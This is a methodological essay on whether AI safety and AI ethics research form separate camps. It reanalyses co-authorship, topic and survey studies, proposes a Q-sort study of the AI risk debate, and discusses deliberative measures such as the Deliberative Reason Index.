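This matches the published 83.1%, so the calculation has only two groups. (The total is higher than either group's figure because a crossing tie counts against both groups but appears only once in the total.)

Roytburg and Miller must have included mixed authors. A pure safety author has never written a paper with an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has never written one with a safety keyword, so the two can never have written a paper together. With only pure authors, homophily would be 100% by definition. The 16.9% of ties that cross must involve mixed authors whom Roytburg and Miller assigned to one side, presumably the side that more of their keywords belonged to.

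The 83.1% therefore almost certainly includes ties between mixed authors. A tie between two people who each write about both bias and loss of control would count as evidence of separation if they leaned the same way. There may be many such ties. Even if mixed authors had only an average number of ties and found their co-authors at random, about three-quarters of all ties would involve at least one mixed author.

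The remaining finding is that people who lean towards one field mostly write with others who lean the same way. This tendency is real, but "schism" is a strong word for it when half the people in the network have worked with both vocabularies.

The 51% figure, in turn, may overstate the overlap between the fields. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher could be counted as mixed for mentioning a test. People who write more papers also have more chances to use a keyword incidentally. Among all 20,690 authors, most of whom had only one paper, 18.3% were mixed.

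The comparison with random networks also makes the separation look more surprising than it is, because co-authors get their labels partly from the paper they share. Suppose two people write one paper together and one more each alone, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If another toss settles each tie, each person has a 75% chance of ending up with the shared paper's label. Their labels will match 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, although nobody chose a co-author by field. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

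### A few busy people

Roytburg and Miller also traced the chains of co-authors that link the two fields. The 5% of authors with the most ties lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the fields. (In the abstract, the 5% refers to papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that this connection is fragile and depends on a handful of brokers.

| Share of shortest safety–ethics routes that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled |
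|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% |

The results in the right-hand column, where the "safety" and "ethics" labels are assigned at random, undermine this conclusion. A few people still account for nearly all the connections between the two groups, and removing them disrupts those connections about as much. Most of the concentration arises because some researchers write many papers with many co-authors.

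The share of author pairs that are connected at all is better evidence of separation. Counting only connections within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But ethics researchers are slightly less likely to be connected to each other (15.0% of pairs) than to safety researchers, while 23.6% of safety–safety pairs are connected. This suggests that ethics research is scattered among many small groups.

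Comparing AI safety and AI ethics with other neighbouring specialities would also help show whether the gap between them is unusual. Researchers who work on machine translation and on image recognition may be just as far apart, but their separation isn't considered a schism.

### What they study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers by subject. The 1,775 ethics papers are all those published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, some of it not peer-reviewed.

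Some concerns appear almost entirely on one side. Ethics papers discuss racial disparities, facial recognition, algorithms that manage workers, and people who can't challenge automated decisions. Safety papers discuss catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models, outsiders maliciously tampering with the reward signals that AI systems learn from, and collusion between AI systems. The remedies also differ. Only ethics papers propose involving affected people in the design of a system, while most attempts to trace a model's internal computations are in safety papers.

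Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found problems that both fields work on, though often with different questions in mind.

| Shared problem | AI ethics | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque systems | Do people get an explanation they can act on? | Can developers understand, monitor and control what happens inside a model? |
| Poor benchmarks and reproducibility | Do evaluations capture fair outcomes? | Do they capture misuse, weak robustness and uncontrollable abilities? |
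| Inadequate governance | Who is liable and accountable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Does the data include stolen or abusive material? | What has the model memorised, and how well does it generalise? |
| Changed conditions after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |

A sceptic could say that the two fields share only the words in the left-hand column. A rejected loan applicant asking what to change and an engineer looking for signs of deception in a model both want "transparency", but they need different things. One of the two authors assigned the papers to categories from titles and abstracts alone, and nobody checked the results independently, so we can't tell how much of the overlap depends on broad category names. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also decided in advance which papers belonged to which field, so they can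 show that the two collections overlap, but not that researchers fall into two fields.

The two fields clearly share some problems as well as vocabulary. Researchers in both complain that tests of AI systems often fail to measure what they are meant to measure. A solution from one field can also cause a problem that concerns the other. For example, methods for reducing toxic language in a model can bias it against marginalised groups.

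AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely discuss each other's field in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to read the full texts of papers and found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. Only 32 papers attack the other field's way of seeing AI risk, one of four modes of engagement that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish. The quarrel that dominates public perception of the two fields is nearly absent from their research papers.

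### Why shared problems do not produce shared papers

Co-authorship is better evidence of who works together than of who agrees. Heart surgeons and epidemiologists, for example, both want fewer people to die of heart disease, but they seldom write papers together because they train in different departments, use different methods and publish in different journals.

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, mainly to find out why so few of them study how AI affects people by observing or questioning those people. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one research area. Researchers whose main area was technical collaborated across disciplines the least. But researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on the severity of four risks, which included biased decisions and human extinction.

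The interviews suggest that practical obstacles matter a great deal, and can put researchers on one side of a co-authorship network without any disagreement about AI risk. One participant put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI. A doctoral student interested in AI's social effects planned to "shoehorn in" the topics that seemed important, because the student's supervisor wanted better benchmark scores. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with human participants for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

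Bo and colleagues conclude that the barrier between safety and ethics is a lack of access to knowledge and people rather than disagreement about what matters. This is plausible, but their sample made that result more likely. They recruited mostly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, so people who want to avoid the other field probably did not attend. The research areas in the survey were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative, so someone who chose two of them did not necessarily work in both safety and ethics.

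### Abstract and tangible risks on LessWrong

Much of the argument about superintelligence developed on the online forum LessWrong and does not appear in conference papers. Researchers used a program to classify 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The program compared each post with example sentences about abstract risks, such as a superintelligence that destroys humanity while pursuing some trivial goal, and tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. Its classifications matched the researchers' judgement on 85% of a sample of 40 posts.

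After ChatGPT's release, the share of posts mainly about tangible risks rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. The researchers report that 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds, and conclude that the forum had not split into camps.

The 94% figure is hard to accept as it stands. The forum posts came from about 450 authors, roughly two posts each, so 94% of them could have written both kinds only if nearly everyone had written exactly two posts, one of each. The figure may describe a smaller group of frequent authors. When the researchers counted only the most clear-cut posts, the overlap fell to 2.3%, but few authors can have had two such posts to compare. The researchers also had trouble sorting many posts because the same post discussed both kinds of risk, which is more convincing evidence of overlap.

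This is evidence against a division between people who worry about future superintelligence and people who worry about present misuse. It provides little evidence about AI ethics, because the tangible risks in the study were mostly malware and weapons, not discrimination or surveillance.

### The distraction argument

If the research fields mostly ignore each other, the public quarrel needs another explanation. Much of it is over whether talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said that such talk draws the public and regulators away from "the concrete harms of AI today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a *Nature* editorial that called existential-risk narratives fearmongering.

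Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles and interviews. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it
- it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation
- it lets AI companies frame the public debate around future risks
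- it leads politicians to focus legislation on possible future systems

If it has these effects, the argument continues, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the claim that fear of AI distracts from its present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the growing fear. They also argue that more investment could pay for work on present harms, and that executives, though prominent in the debate, are far from its only voices. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so critics may not regard them as neutral. Their objections also mainly show that the critics have not proved cause and effect, and do not rule out that distraction occurred.

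A simpler version of the charge does not depend on any of the four effects. An essay in the magazine Undark argued that money and attention are finite, so putting speculative risks first leaves less for other problems. It pointed out that the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk used the word "priority".

Whether this version is right depends on where the resources would otherwise have gone. A donor who funds research on loss of control might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention, in which case AI ethics has lost nothing. But if a parliamentary committee has one afternoon for AI and spends it on superintelligence, it has no time left to discuss hiring software.

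### Testing the argument on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The treatment groups saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

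Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

| Outcome rated | February | May | June |
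|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. They increased that concern in February. It fell by 0.42 in May, but the fall narrowly missed significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. In every group in June, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

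This is good evidence against the form of the distraction argument in which frightened readers stop caring about bias and misinformation. Hoes put the result more cautiously than the article's title does, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones. Reading five headlines in one sitting also influences people much less than several years of news coverage.

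The ratings cannot settle the argument about resources, because participants did not have to choose between risks. They could rate both extinction and discrimination 9 out of 10, whereas a foundation that spends money on one has less to spend on the other. The conservation survey had the same weakness. The critics were also mostly concerned with regulators, funders and executives, who may respond to an extinction warning quite differently from online volunteers.

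To test that part of the charge, researchers would have to follow grants, bills and committee hearings from before the 2023 warnings to well after them, and estimate what funders and legislators would have done without the warnings. A fall in the share of AI money going to work on discrimination would not be enough evidence, because that work could still have received more money than before if the total grew quickly enough.

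## What would a Q study of the AI risk debate have to look like, and what would it settle?

Q researchers have begun to study AI, but mostly particular uses of it. The programme of the Q Conference (2026), for example, includes studies of AI in graduate coursework, news production and music. A study of the whole risk debate would need broader statements and a more mixed group of participants. The study proposed below has 48 statements, 56 participants and four rival hypotheses, which the researchers write down before anyone sorts the statements. It could settle whether the named camps correspond to shared viewpoints, but not how many people hold each viewpoint or who is right about AI.

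### From submissions and manifestos to 48 cards

The researchers would build the concourse mainly from things people have already said. They could use the submissions on the US AI Action Plan, manifestos like the three that Oldenburg and Papyshev compared, the interviews that Anthis and colleagues held with AI professionals, and the worries that researchers described to Karanam's team. These sources over-represent people who write in English and know how to address a government or a journal, so the researchers would also interview about 20 people who seldom write submissions, such as workers who label training data in Nairobi, union organisers and people who live next to data centres. They would also include the comments that Carvão and colleagues discarded, because a blunt rejection of AI is a point of view even if it doesn't help an official draft a plan.

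Drawing cards at random from this collection would reproduce its imbalances. In *From Concourse to Q Sample to Testing Theory*, Brown, Baltrinic and Jencius (2019) recall that William Stephenson noticed this problem when he studied Carl Jung's personality types, because Jung had written far more about introverts than extraverts. The remedy is to balance the set by category and, within each category, choose statements that differ as much as possible. Brown and his colleagues used this procedure to evaluate a programme for schoolteachers, reducing 45,000 words of feedback to 562 statements and then to 50 cards.

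A Q study of the AI risk debate could use 48 statements, eight on each of six themes. Participants could sort them into eleven columns, with two statements in each end column and eight in the middle one. With 48 statements, a loading has to reach 0.37 to be significant at the 1% level. The table gives ten draft statements.

| Theme | Draft statement |
|---|---|
| Speed of progress | AI is advancing faster than society can adapt. |
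| Speed of progress | However capable AI becomes, it will take decades to change how most people live. |
| Nature of the systems | An AI system is a tool, however human it may seem. |
| Nature of the systems | Companies are building something they may not be able to switch off. |
| Kinds of harm | The harm AI does now matters more than the harm it might do one day. |
| Kinds of harm | Generative AI is theft from the people whose work it learned from. |
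| Who holds power | I worry more about who controls AI than about AI escaping control. |
| Who should act | AI companies should not be the ones to decide which risks are acceptable. |
| What should be done | Governments should forbid the development of AI that surpasses people. |
| What should be done | Delaying AI would cost lives that it could have saved. |

The final cards would stay close to the original wording of the statements. Each should make only one claim, so that it is clear what a participant who rejects the card disagrees with.

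Raffaele Zanoli and two colleagues warn in their abstract for the Q Conference that if participants sort claims that are simply true or false, the factors may reflect differences in what people know or which sources they trust. But much of the disagreement about AI risk is about forecasts, so a Q-set limited to values would leave out a large part of the debate. A reasonable compromise is to include forecasts that nobody can check yet and exclude anything a participant could look up, such as how much electricity data centres use.

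### Fifty-six participants

The P-set could consist of eight employees of AI companies, eight officials, seven AI safety researchers, seven AI ethics researchers, seven accelerationists, seven trade unionists, six environmental campaigners and six people who fit none of these groups. At least 24 of the 56, spread across the groups, should live outside the United States and Europe. The company employees should include engineers and sales staff as well as members of safety teams.

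Suppose the researchers instead invited the 20 best-known people from each of three camps: safety, ethics and accelerationism. The analysis would probably produce three distinct factors, because many of these people are well known for expressing their camp's position more purely than their colleagues do. The researchers would conclude that the camps are real, but they would miss anyone who combines the positions differently, as the market sceptics did in conservation.

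Recruiting people by their credentials can also narrow a study's sample. Saeri and colleagues looked for experts on AI risk, and most of their panel came from North America and Europe. Only 4% worked for companies developing the most advanced models.

To reduce these biases, the researchers would recruit by occupation and country, and ask participants which camp they belong to only after the sort. They would also ask each participant to suggest someone who cares about AI but disagrees with them, because people who recommend their friends tend to fill a study with one viewpoint. After the first 40 sorts, the researchers would fill the remaining 16 places with people similar to the participants who matched no factor, since some of those participants may share a viewpoint.

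### Four hypotheses and the patterns they predict

The hypotheses predict different correlations between the Q sorts of safety researchers, ethics researchers and accelerationists. The table shows idealised patterns. In real data, individual differences would pull the correlations towards zero, and beliefs that everyone shares would raise all of them.

| Hypothesis | Safety and ethics | Safety and accelerationism | Ethics and accelerationism |
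|---|---|---|---|
| One axis from worried to unworried | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Three separate viewpoints | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| Two independent questions | Near zero | Near zero | Negative |
| Viewpoints that cut across the camps | Same as within a camp | Same as within a camp | Same as within a camp |

If the debate runs along one axis, worried people will load positively on a single factor and unworried people negatively. Views that everyone shares could produce a second factor on which everybody loads positively. A further factor that separated equally worried people would refute the one-axis hypothesis, provided it held up under parallel analysis and bootstrapping.

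If safety, ethics and accelerationism are separate viewpoints, the analysis will produce three factors, each defined mainly by people from one camp. The hypothesis fails if safety and ethics researchers load on the same factor, or if the members of one camp are spread across several.

The third possibility is that people are answering two independent questions: how far AI will transform society, and how far governments should intervene. Roughly, safety researchers expect a transformation and want intervention, accelerationists expect a transformation and oppose intervention, and many ethics researchers doubt the transformation but want intervention. Ethics researchers and accelerationists would then disagree on both questions, so their sorts would be opposites. Safety researchers would agree with each of the other groups on one question and disagree on the other, so the correlation between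 their sorts and either group's would be close to zero.

There should also be a fourth group, who think AI is overrated and would leave it alone. If the researchers search thoroughly for such people and find almost none, the two questions are not independent. The hypothesis would also fail if people who expected more change nearly always wanted more intervention.

Varimax rotation would hide this third pattern, because one factor would run from safety researchers to people who would leave AI alone, and the other from ethics researchers to accelerationists. The two underlying questions lie halfway between these axes, so an analyst would have to rotate the axes by 45 degrees to see them, and should publish both versions.

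The fourth hypothesis is that a person's camp is only weakly related to their viewpoint. For example, a union organiser, an ethics researcher and a safety researcher who has left a laboratory might share a distrust of AI companies. To test this, the researchers would compare the average correlation between people in the same camp with the average between people in different camps, then shuffle the camp labels thousands of times to see how large a difference arises by chance. A much larger difference in the real data would refute the hypothesis.

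The Q-set should be balanced, because a set with 30 cards about danger and only five about policy would almost certainly produce a single axis. Two of the six themes, speed and the nature of the systems, bear on whether AI will transform society, and two others bear on intervention, so each question gets 16 cards. Since the choice of cards can affect the result, a second team should draw another 48 from the same concourse, and a dozen participants should sort both sets.

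Brown and colleagues add that Q studies can test theories by having people sort the same cards several times under different instructions, though few Q researchers do this. In one study, a voter sorted government policies by her own preferences, by what would benefit her, by what would cost her, and by what each party would do. Her preferences were unrelated to what would benefit her, which counted against the theory that voters calculate their gains.

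In the AI study, a dozen safety and ethics researchers could sort the cards a second time, as they think a typical member of the other group would. If the safety researchers' guesses barely correlate with how ethics researchers actually sorted the cards, the safety researchers are partly arguing against views that ethics researchers don't hold.

### Comparing viewpoints, alliances and numbers

A Q study identifies viewpoints, a discourse network identifies public alliances, and a survey measures how common an opinion is. To compare viewpoints with alliances, researchers need the same people in both the Q study and the network. Suppose 20 of the 56 participants speak often enough in public for coders to record where they stand on many of the 48 statements. Each of the 190 possible pairs would then have two scores, the correlation between their private sorts and their agreement in the network.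 If the two scores rise and fall together, public coalitions largely follow shared viewpoints. Because each person belongs to 19 pairs, the pairs aren't independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the evidence. The researchers would instead have to shuffle the names in one set of scores many times and count how often a relationship as strong appears by chance.

A survey could then measure how common the viewpoints are. The researchers would choose the ten or twelve cards that best separate the viewpoints and show them to several thousand people. They should show the cards in groups of four and ask people which one they agree with most and which least, because people who rate statements one at a time can avoid trade-offs. Repeating a few of Field's statements would also show whether Field's two clusters of beliefs reappear in a larger sample.

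Many people may match none of the viewpoints, and the survey should report how many. In a Q study of nursing education in Kyrgyzstan, described at the Q Conference, only 92 of 163 participants loaded on one of the three factors.

Mismatches between the three results could be the most informative part of the project.

| Mismatch | What it might mean |
|---|---|
| Two people sort the cards alike but are not allies in public | They compete for money or attention, their employers restrict what they say, or they have never addressed the same claims |
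| Two people are allies in public but sort the cards differently | They have an alliance of convenience, or understand a shared storyline in different ways |
| A viewpoint is common in the survey but absent from the network | The people who hold it have no prominent spokesperson |
| A viewpoint is prominent in the network but rare in the survey | A few people speak a great deal, or journalists like to quote them |

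The survey would have weaknesses of its own, especially in its results for minorities. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) cite two sets of British survey results that put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%, though the results for the majority showed no such discrepancy. They also reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently, and 38 did not get feedback from participants while designing the questions. A survey of views on AI risk should at least be tested first in every country where it will run, with local researchers who can change the questions.

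### "Safety" in three jurisdictions

A card saying "AI should be safe" would hide differences between viewpoints, because people could agree with it for incompatible reasons. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined which words occur unusually often near "safety" in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The table lists the three terms most closely associated with it in each jurisdiction.

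| Jurisdiction | Terms most closely associated with "safety" |
|---|---|
| European Union | health, security, trustworthy AI |
| United States | robustness, reliability, risk mitigation |
| China | stability, evaluation or testing, rights and interests |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a translator has to add words to distinguish them. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three jurisdictions are governing fundamentally different things under the same name. That goes further than their evidence, because their texts include a European law, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, which would use different vocabularies on any subject. Still, the differences are large enough to spoil a Q-sort.

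The researchers should replace such words with what they stand for. Instead of "We need more work on alignment", one card could read "AI should do what its developers intend" and another "AI should refuse orders that would harm the public". Some people who support "alignment" will rank these two cards far apart. The researchers could deliberately keep one vague card, such as "AI must be safe". If it ranks high in several viewpoints and interviewees mean different things by it, the researchers have found a storyline.

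Independent translators should translate the cards back into the original language to reveal changes in meaning. A few speakers of each language should then explain every card in their own words before the main study begins.

### Views that change and participants who can be recognised

Opinions on AI can change within months, so the researchers should collect all the sorts within about six weeks. If a major incident happens partway through, they can compare the sorts from before and after it. Twenty participants should repeat the sort after three weeks and again after six months. The first repeat would measure the reliability that Q researchers normally assume to be 0.8. If the correlation with the original sorts were 0.8 after three weeks but 0.5 after six months, either the participants' views or their understanding of the cards would have changed. The researchers would need to ask them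 which, because someone may place "Companies are building something they may not be able to switch off" higher only because newer systems act more independently.

Anonymity is harder to protect in this debate than in most. A description such as "chief executive, AI company, United States" fits very few people. Each person's sort is also likely to be unique, since 48 cards fit the grid in about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways, and anyone who knows a person's opinions well might recognise their sort without a name. Explanations in people's own words are riskier still. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, a study of moral values, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) treated the reasons participants gave for their 16 most extreme placements as potentially identifying, and restricted access to them.

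The AI study could publish the viewpoints and the correlations between participants, but not individual sorts together with job titles. Participants should approve every quotation. An independent custodian would have to match the private sorts to the public statements used in the discourse network, then give the researchers only the pairs of numbers, without names. Outsiders need the original sorts to check the choice of factors, so the custodian could let them run their own analysis without taking a copy of the data.

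### Can language models write the cards?

Language models could save the researchers weeks of work. Susan Ramlo, a Q researcher at the University of Akron, accepts in her abstract for the Q Conference that the models can scan large collections of text and help draft statements. Amanda Wolf of Victoria University of Wellington asks at the same conference what a concourse is when researchers make the statements rather than find them. If a statement expresses an opinion that participants have never heard anyone express, researchers may learn little about the debate from how participants rank that statement.

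April Nauman and Arlene Borthwick are testing the practice by having models produce concourses on anti-racist teaching, a subject for which they already have two human-made ones. The one drawn from academic literature reflected scholars' concerns, and the one drawn from teachers' answers reflected teachers' concerns. A model trained on far more articles than staff-room conversations could easily reproduce the first and miss the second.

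Using AI models to prepare a Q study of the AI risk debate adds a conflict of interest, because the companies that make the leading models are parties to the debate. A sensible rule would let models search for statements and group them, but require the statement on every card to come from an identifiable text or interview.

### Simulated participants

Having a language model play 56 participants would be much cheaper than recruiting them. Ramlo rejects this on principle, because a Q-sort expresses a person's experience, which a model doesn't have. Recent tests also provide a more practical objection.

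Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the characteristics and values of one real participant in the European Social Survey. They compared two models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the real participants' answers. The correlation was only 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. The description in the prompt accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's. The models' answers also varied along only about five dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people. Running the same prompt again restored little of the missing variety.

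A model told to answer as a Brazilian trade unionist would therefore probably sort the cards according to a stereotype of one. Because the label would largely determine the sort, the results would favour the hypothesis of separate camps and hide viewpoints that cut across them. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with an American survey on 52 attitude questions and found that the models exaggerated the main dimension of disagreement and missed secondary ones. That distortion would favour the single-axis hypothesis.

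Zheng and colleagues tested models on actual Q-sorts by having 35 people and 12 models rank 140 moral statements. The people's rankings showed three viewpoints. They ran each model ten times at each of two randomness settings. The median correlation between a model's average ranking and the human viewpoint it most resembled was 0.14, below the 0.17 needed for significance at the 5% level under the usual formula for 140 statements.

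Two models gave the same sort every time, so counting repeated runs of either as separate participants would look like complete agreement. When the prompt for another model, GPT-5.1, was reworded, its average rankings correlated with the original ones at only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other, though this check used just three runs per wording. The models did the same task as the people and were not given a particular person to imitate, so the study does not directly test simulation. Stronger models have since replaced them, but the newer models in the study did not consistently resemble people more than the older ones did.

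The best evidence for simulation comes from *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which describes a language model conditioned on how people's traits vary together in real data. Its synthetic respondents reproduced the five familiar dimensions of personality fairly well, with an average similarity of about 0.85 on questions the model had not seen in training. This approach first needs human data, which psychologists have collected on personality for decades, but nobody has the equivalent for views on AI risk.

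Simulated sorters could still help before the real study starts. Suchecki and Florès think synthetic respondents are good enough for testing questionnaires, and a trial run might reveal software faults or cards that duplicate one another. The researchers should delete the simulated sorts before they invite the first participant.

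## What kinds of agreement are possible between opposed discourses?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers might support the same law even if a Q study showed that they hold separate viewpoints. People can agree on facts, values or policy without agreeing on all three. They can also agree on the terms of a dispute, such as which options deserve discussion, while disagreeing about nearly everything else.

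### A road through a rainforest

*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) illustrates these differences by describing three groups in the dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a road through a World Heritage rainforest in northern Australia.

| Group | Most important value | Belief about the road | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The needs of the local community | It helps the community | Keep it |
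| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It helps the environment, for example because tourists come to care about the forest | Keep it |

Preservationists and Optimists share their main value but want opposite policies because they disagree about the road's effects. Pragmatists and Optimists want the same policy for different reasons. The AI debate has similar combinations. For example, two people who fear extinction may disagree about whether a careful company should try to build advanced AI before a careless one does.

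### Agreeing on the terms of a dispute

Meta-consensus is agreement on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate, without agreement on which is right. Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish three forms.

Normative meta-consensus means that people accept one another's values as legitimate, even if they rank them differently. A safety researcher might put humanity's survival first and an ethics researcher justice for people harmed today, while both accept that a government should weigh each. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite psychological research in which people largely agreed on which basic values are legitimate but differed over priorities. If that is right, much of this agreement already exists, and partisans obscure it by attacking their opponents' motives. The charge that concern about extinction grew out of eugenics makes such agreement harder to reach, whether or not the history is accurate.

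Their hardest example is a series of meetings on HIV and AIDS policy in Colorado, where a mediator worked with 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists saw AIDS as a public health issue, and the Christians saw it as a moral one. Both sides wanted fewer deaths from the start, but that did not end the deadlock. They made progress only after they realised that neither side would change the other's values. In the final agreement, the activists accepted moral education in schools and the Christians accepted sexually explicit material for the gay community, though each side still found what it had accepted objectionable. Afterwards, an argument nearly broke out about whether being gay was a choice.

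Epistemic meta-consensus is agreement that a disputed belief is credible and relevant. Someone who doubts that AI systems will escape human control could accept that an informed person might reasonably expect it, and someone who expects it could accept that the doubts are reasonable too. They could then debate what to do under uncertainty instead of whether the subject is worth discussing. Some people in the AI debate are far from this kind of agreement. Sætra and Danaher, for example, quote Joanna Bryson calling existential risk a "fantasy".

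Preference meta-consensus means that people agree on which options are acceptable, or on what the choice between them is about. This can affect who wins a vote. Suppose three people choose between no new rules, licences for developers of the largest models, and a ban on those models:

- Omar prefers no new rules, then licences, then a ban.
- Priya prefers licences, then a ban, then no new rules.
- Ruth prefers a ban, then no new rules, then licences, because she thinks licences would protect the biggest companies from competition.

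Having no new rules beats licences by two votes to one, licences beat a ban, and a ban beats having no new rules. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If Ruth agreed that the choice was only about strictness, she would rank licences second, and licences would beat both other options.

Dryzek and Niemeyer value this form of agreement because it makes votes less arbitrary and harder to manipulate. But Ruth's ranking is not a mistake, because she is also voting on the power of companies. A debate that ordered every option by strictness would hide that reason.

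Agreeing on terms doesn't necessarily push people towards a compromise. Before a citizens' jury discussed the Bloomfield Track, no more than four of the 12 jurors ranked any one of the five options first. Afterwards, seven wanted to close the road, the option at one end of the range. The jurors had come to see the real choice as being between closing the road and keeping it open in any form.

### Seats for discourses

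In 2008 the two theorists proposed "discursive representation", in which discourses are represented instead of persons. Organisers could use a Q study to identify the discourses on an issue, then invite people who load heavily on each factor to a "Chamber of Discourses". The idea suits international problems, which have no single electorate, and AI risk is largely international. A chamber on AI might have three seats for each viewpoint, however many people hold it.

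The researchers' choice of cards and factors would then partly determine who got a seat. The members would be unelected, and voters could not remove them. People who load on two factors might be best at explaining each side to the other, but they would probably not be invited.

### Measuring whether reasons match preferences

The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures whether a discussion has clarified a dispute, even if the participants still disagree. It builds on a measure of consistency between pairs of people that Niemeyer and Dryzek proposed in *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007). Under this measure, two people's policy preferences should differ about as much as their views of the issue do.

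Participants rate or sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and then rank a handful of policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate one correlation for the considerations and another for the policies. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, plot the two correlations on a graph and measure the pair's distance from the diagonal, where they would be equal. With the scaling that *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) describes, this amounts to

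DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ|r₁ − r₂|

where r₁ is a pair's correlation on considerations, r₂ is its correlation on policies and n is the number of pairs. A group scores 1 if the two correlations are equal for every pair, 0 if the average gap is 0.5, and −1 if the average gap is 1.

In this invented example, three people have rated statements about AI and ranked five policies.

| Pair | Correlation on considerations | Correlation on policies | Gap |
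|---|---|---|---|
| Ines and Jonas | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ines and Kemi | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Jonas and Kemi | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

The gaps add up to 1.0, so the group's DRI is 1 − (2/3) × 1.0 = 0.33. Ines and Jonas agree while Ines and Kemi disagree, but both pairs are consistent. Jonas and Kemi see the issue somewhat alike, yet want very different policies. If Kemi thought "outside testing" meant a ban, a conversation could bring their policy rankings closer together. Or they might discover that they disagree about AI companies, which would move their considerations apart. Either change would raise the score.

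The survey has to cover everyone's reasons, as *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) points out. If no statement mentioned the power of companies, Jonas and Kemi might look inconsistent even if they had good reasons for wanting different policies.

### Nineteen forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the DRI to 19 forums in Western countries. Seventeen consisted of ordinary citizens, and the subjects included genome editing, energy and a bridge. The DRI rose in 16 forums, most of all in the Bloomfield Track jury, where it went from −0.07 to 0.49. Eleven of the rises were significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test for an increase. In the researchers' statistical model, taking part in a forum raised the DRI by 0.113 on average.

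Forums improved more when they began with group building, especially when participants worked out their own rules for the discussion. This helped most with complex issues. When the issue was complex, giving a forum more influence over the final decision seemed to lower the score, and the researchers suspect this was because participants started to behave strategically.

The control groups are a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. In Uppsala, 20 people answered the survey twice without deliberating, and their DRI fell from 0.40 to 0.28, a change about as large as the average gain from deliberation. A second control group's DRI hardly changed. A group's score can also rise because people leave, as the more committed climate sceptics did in one Australian forum.

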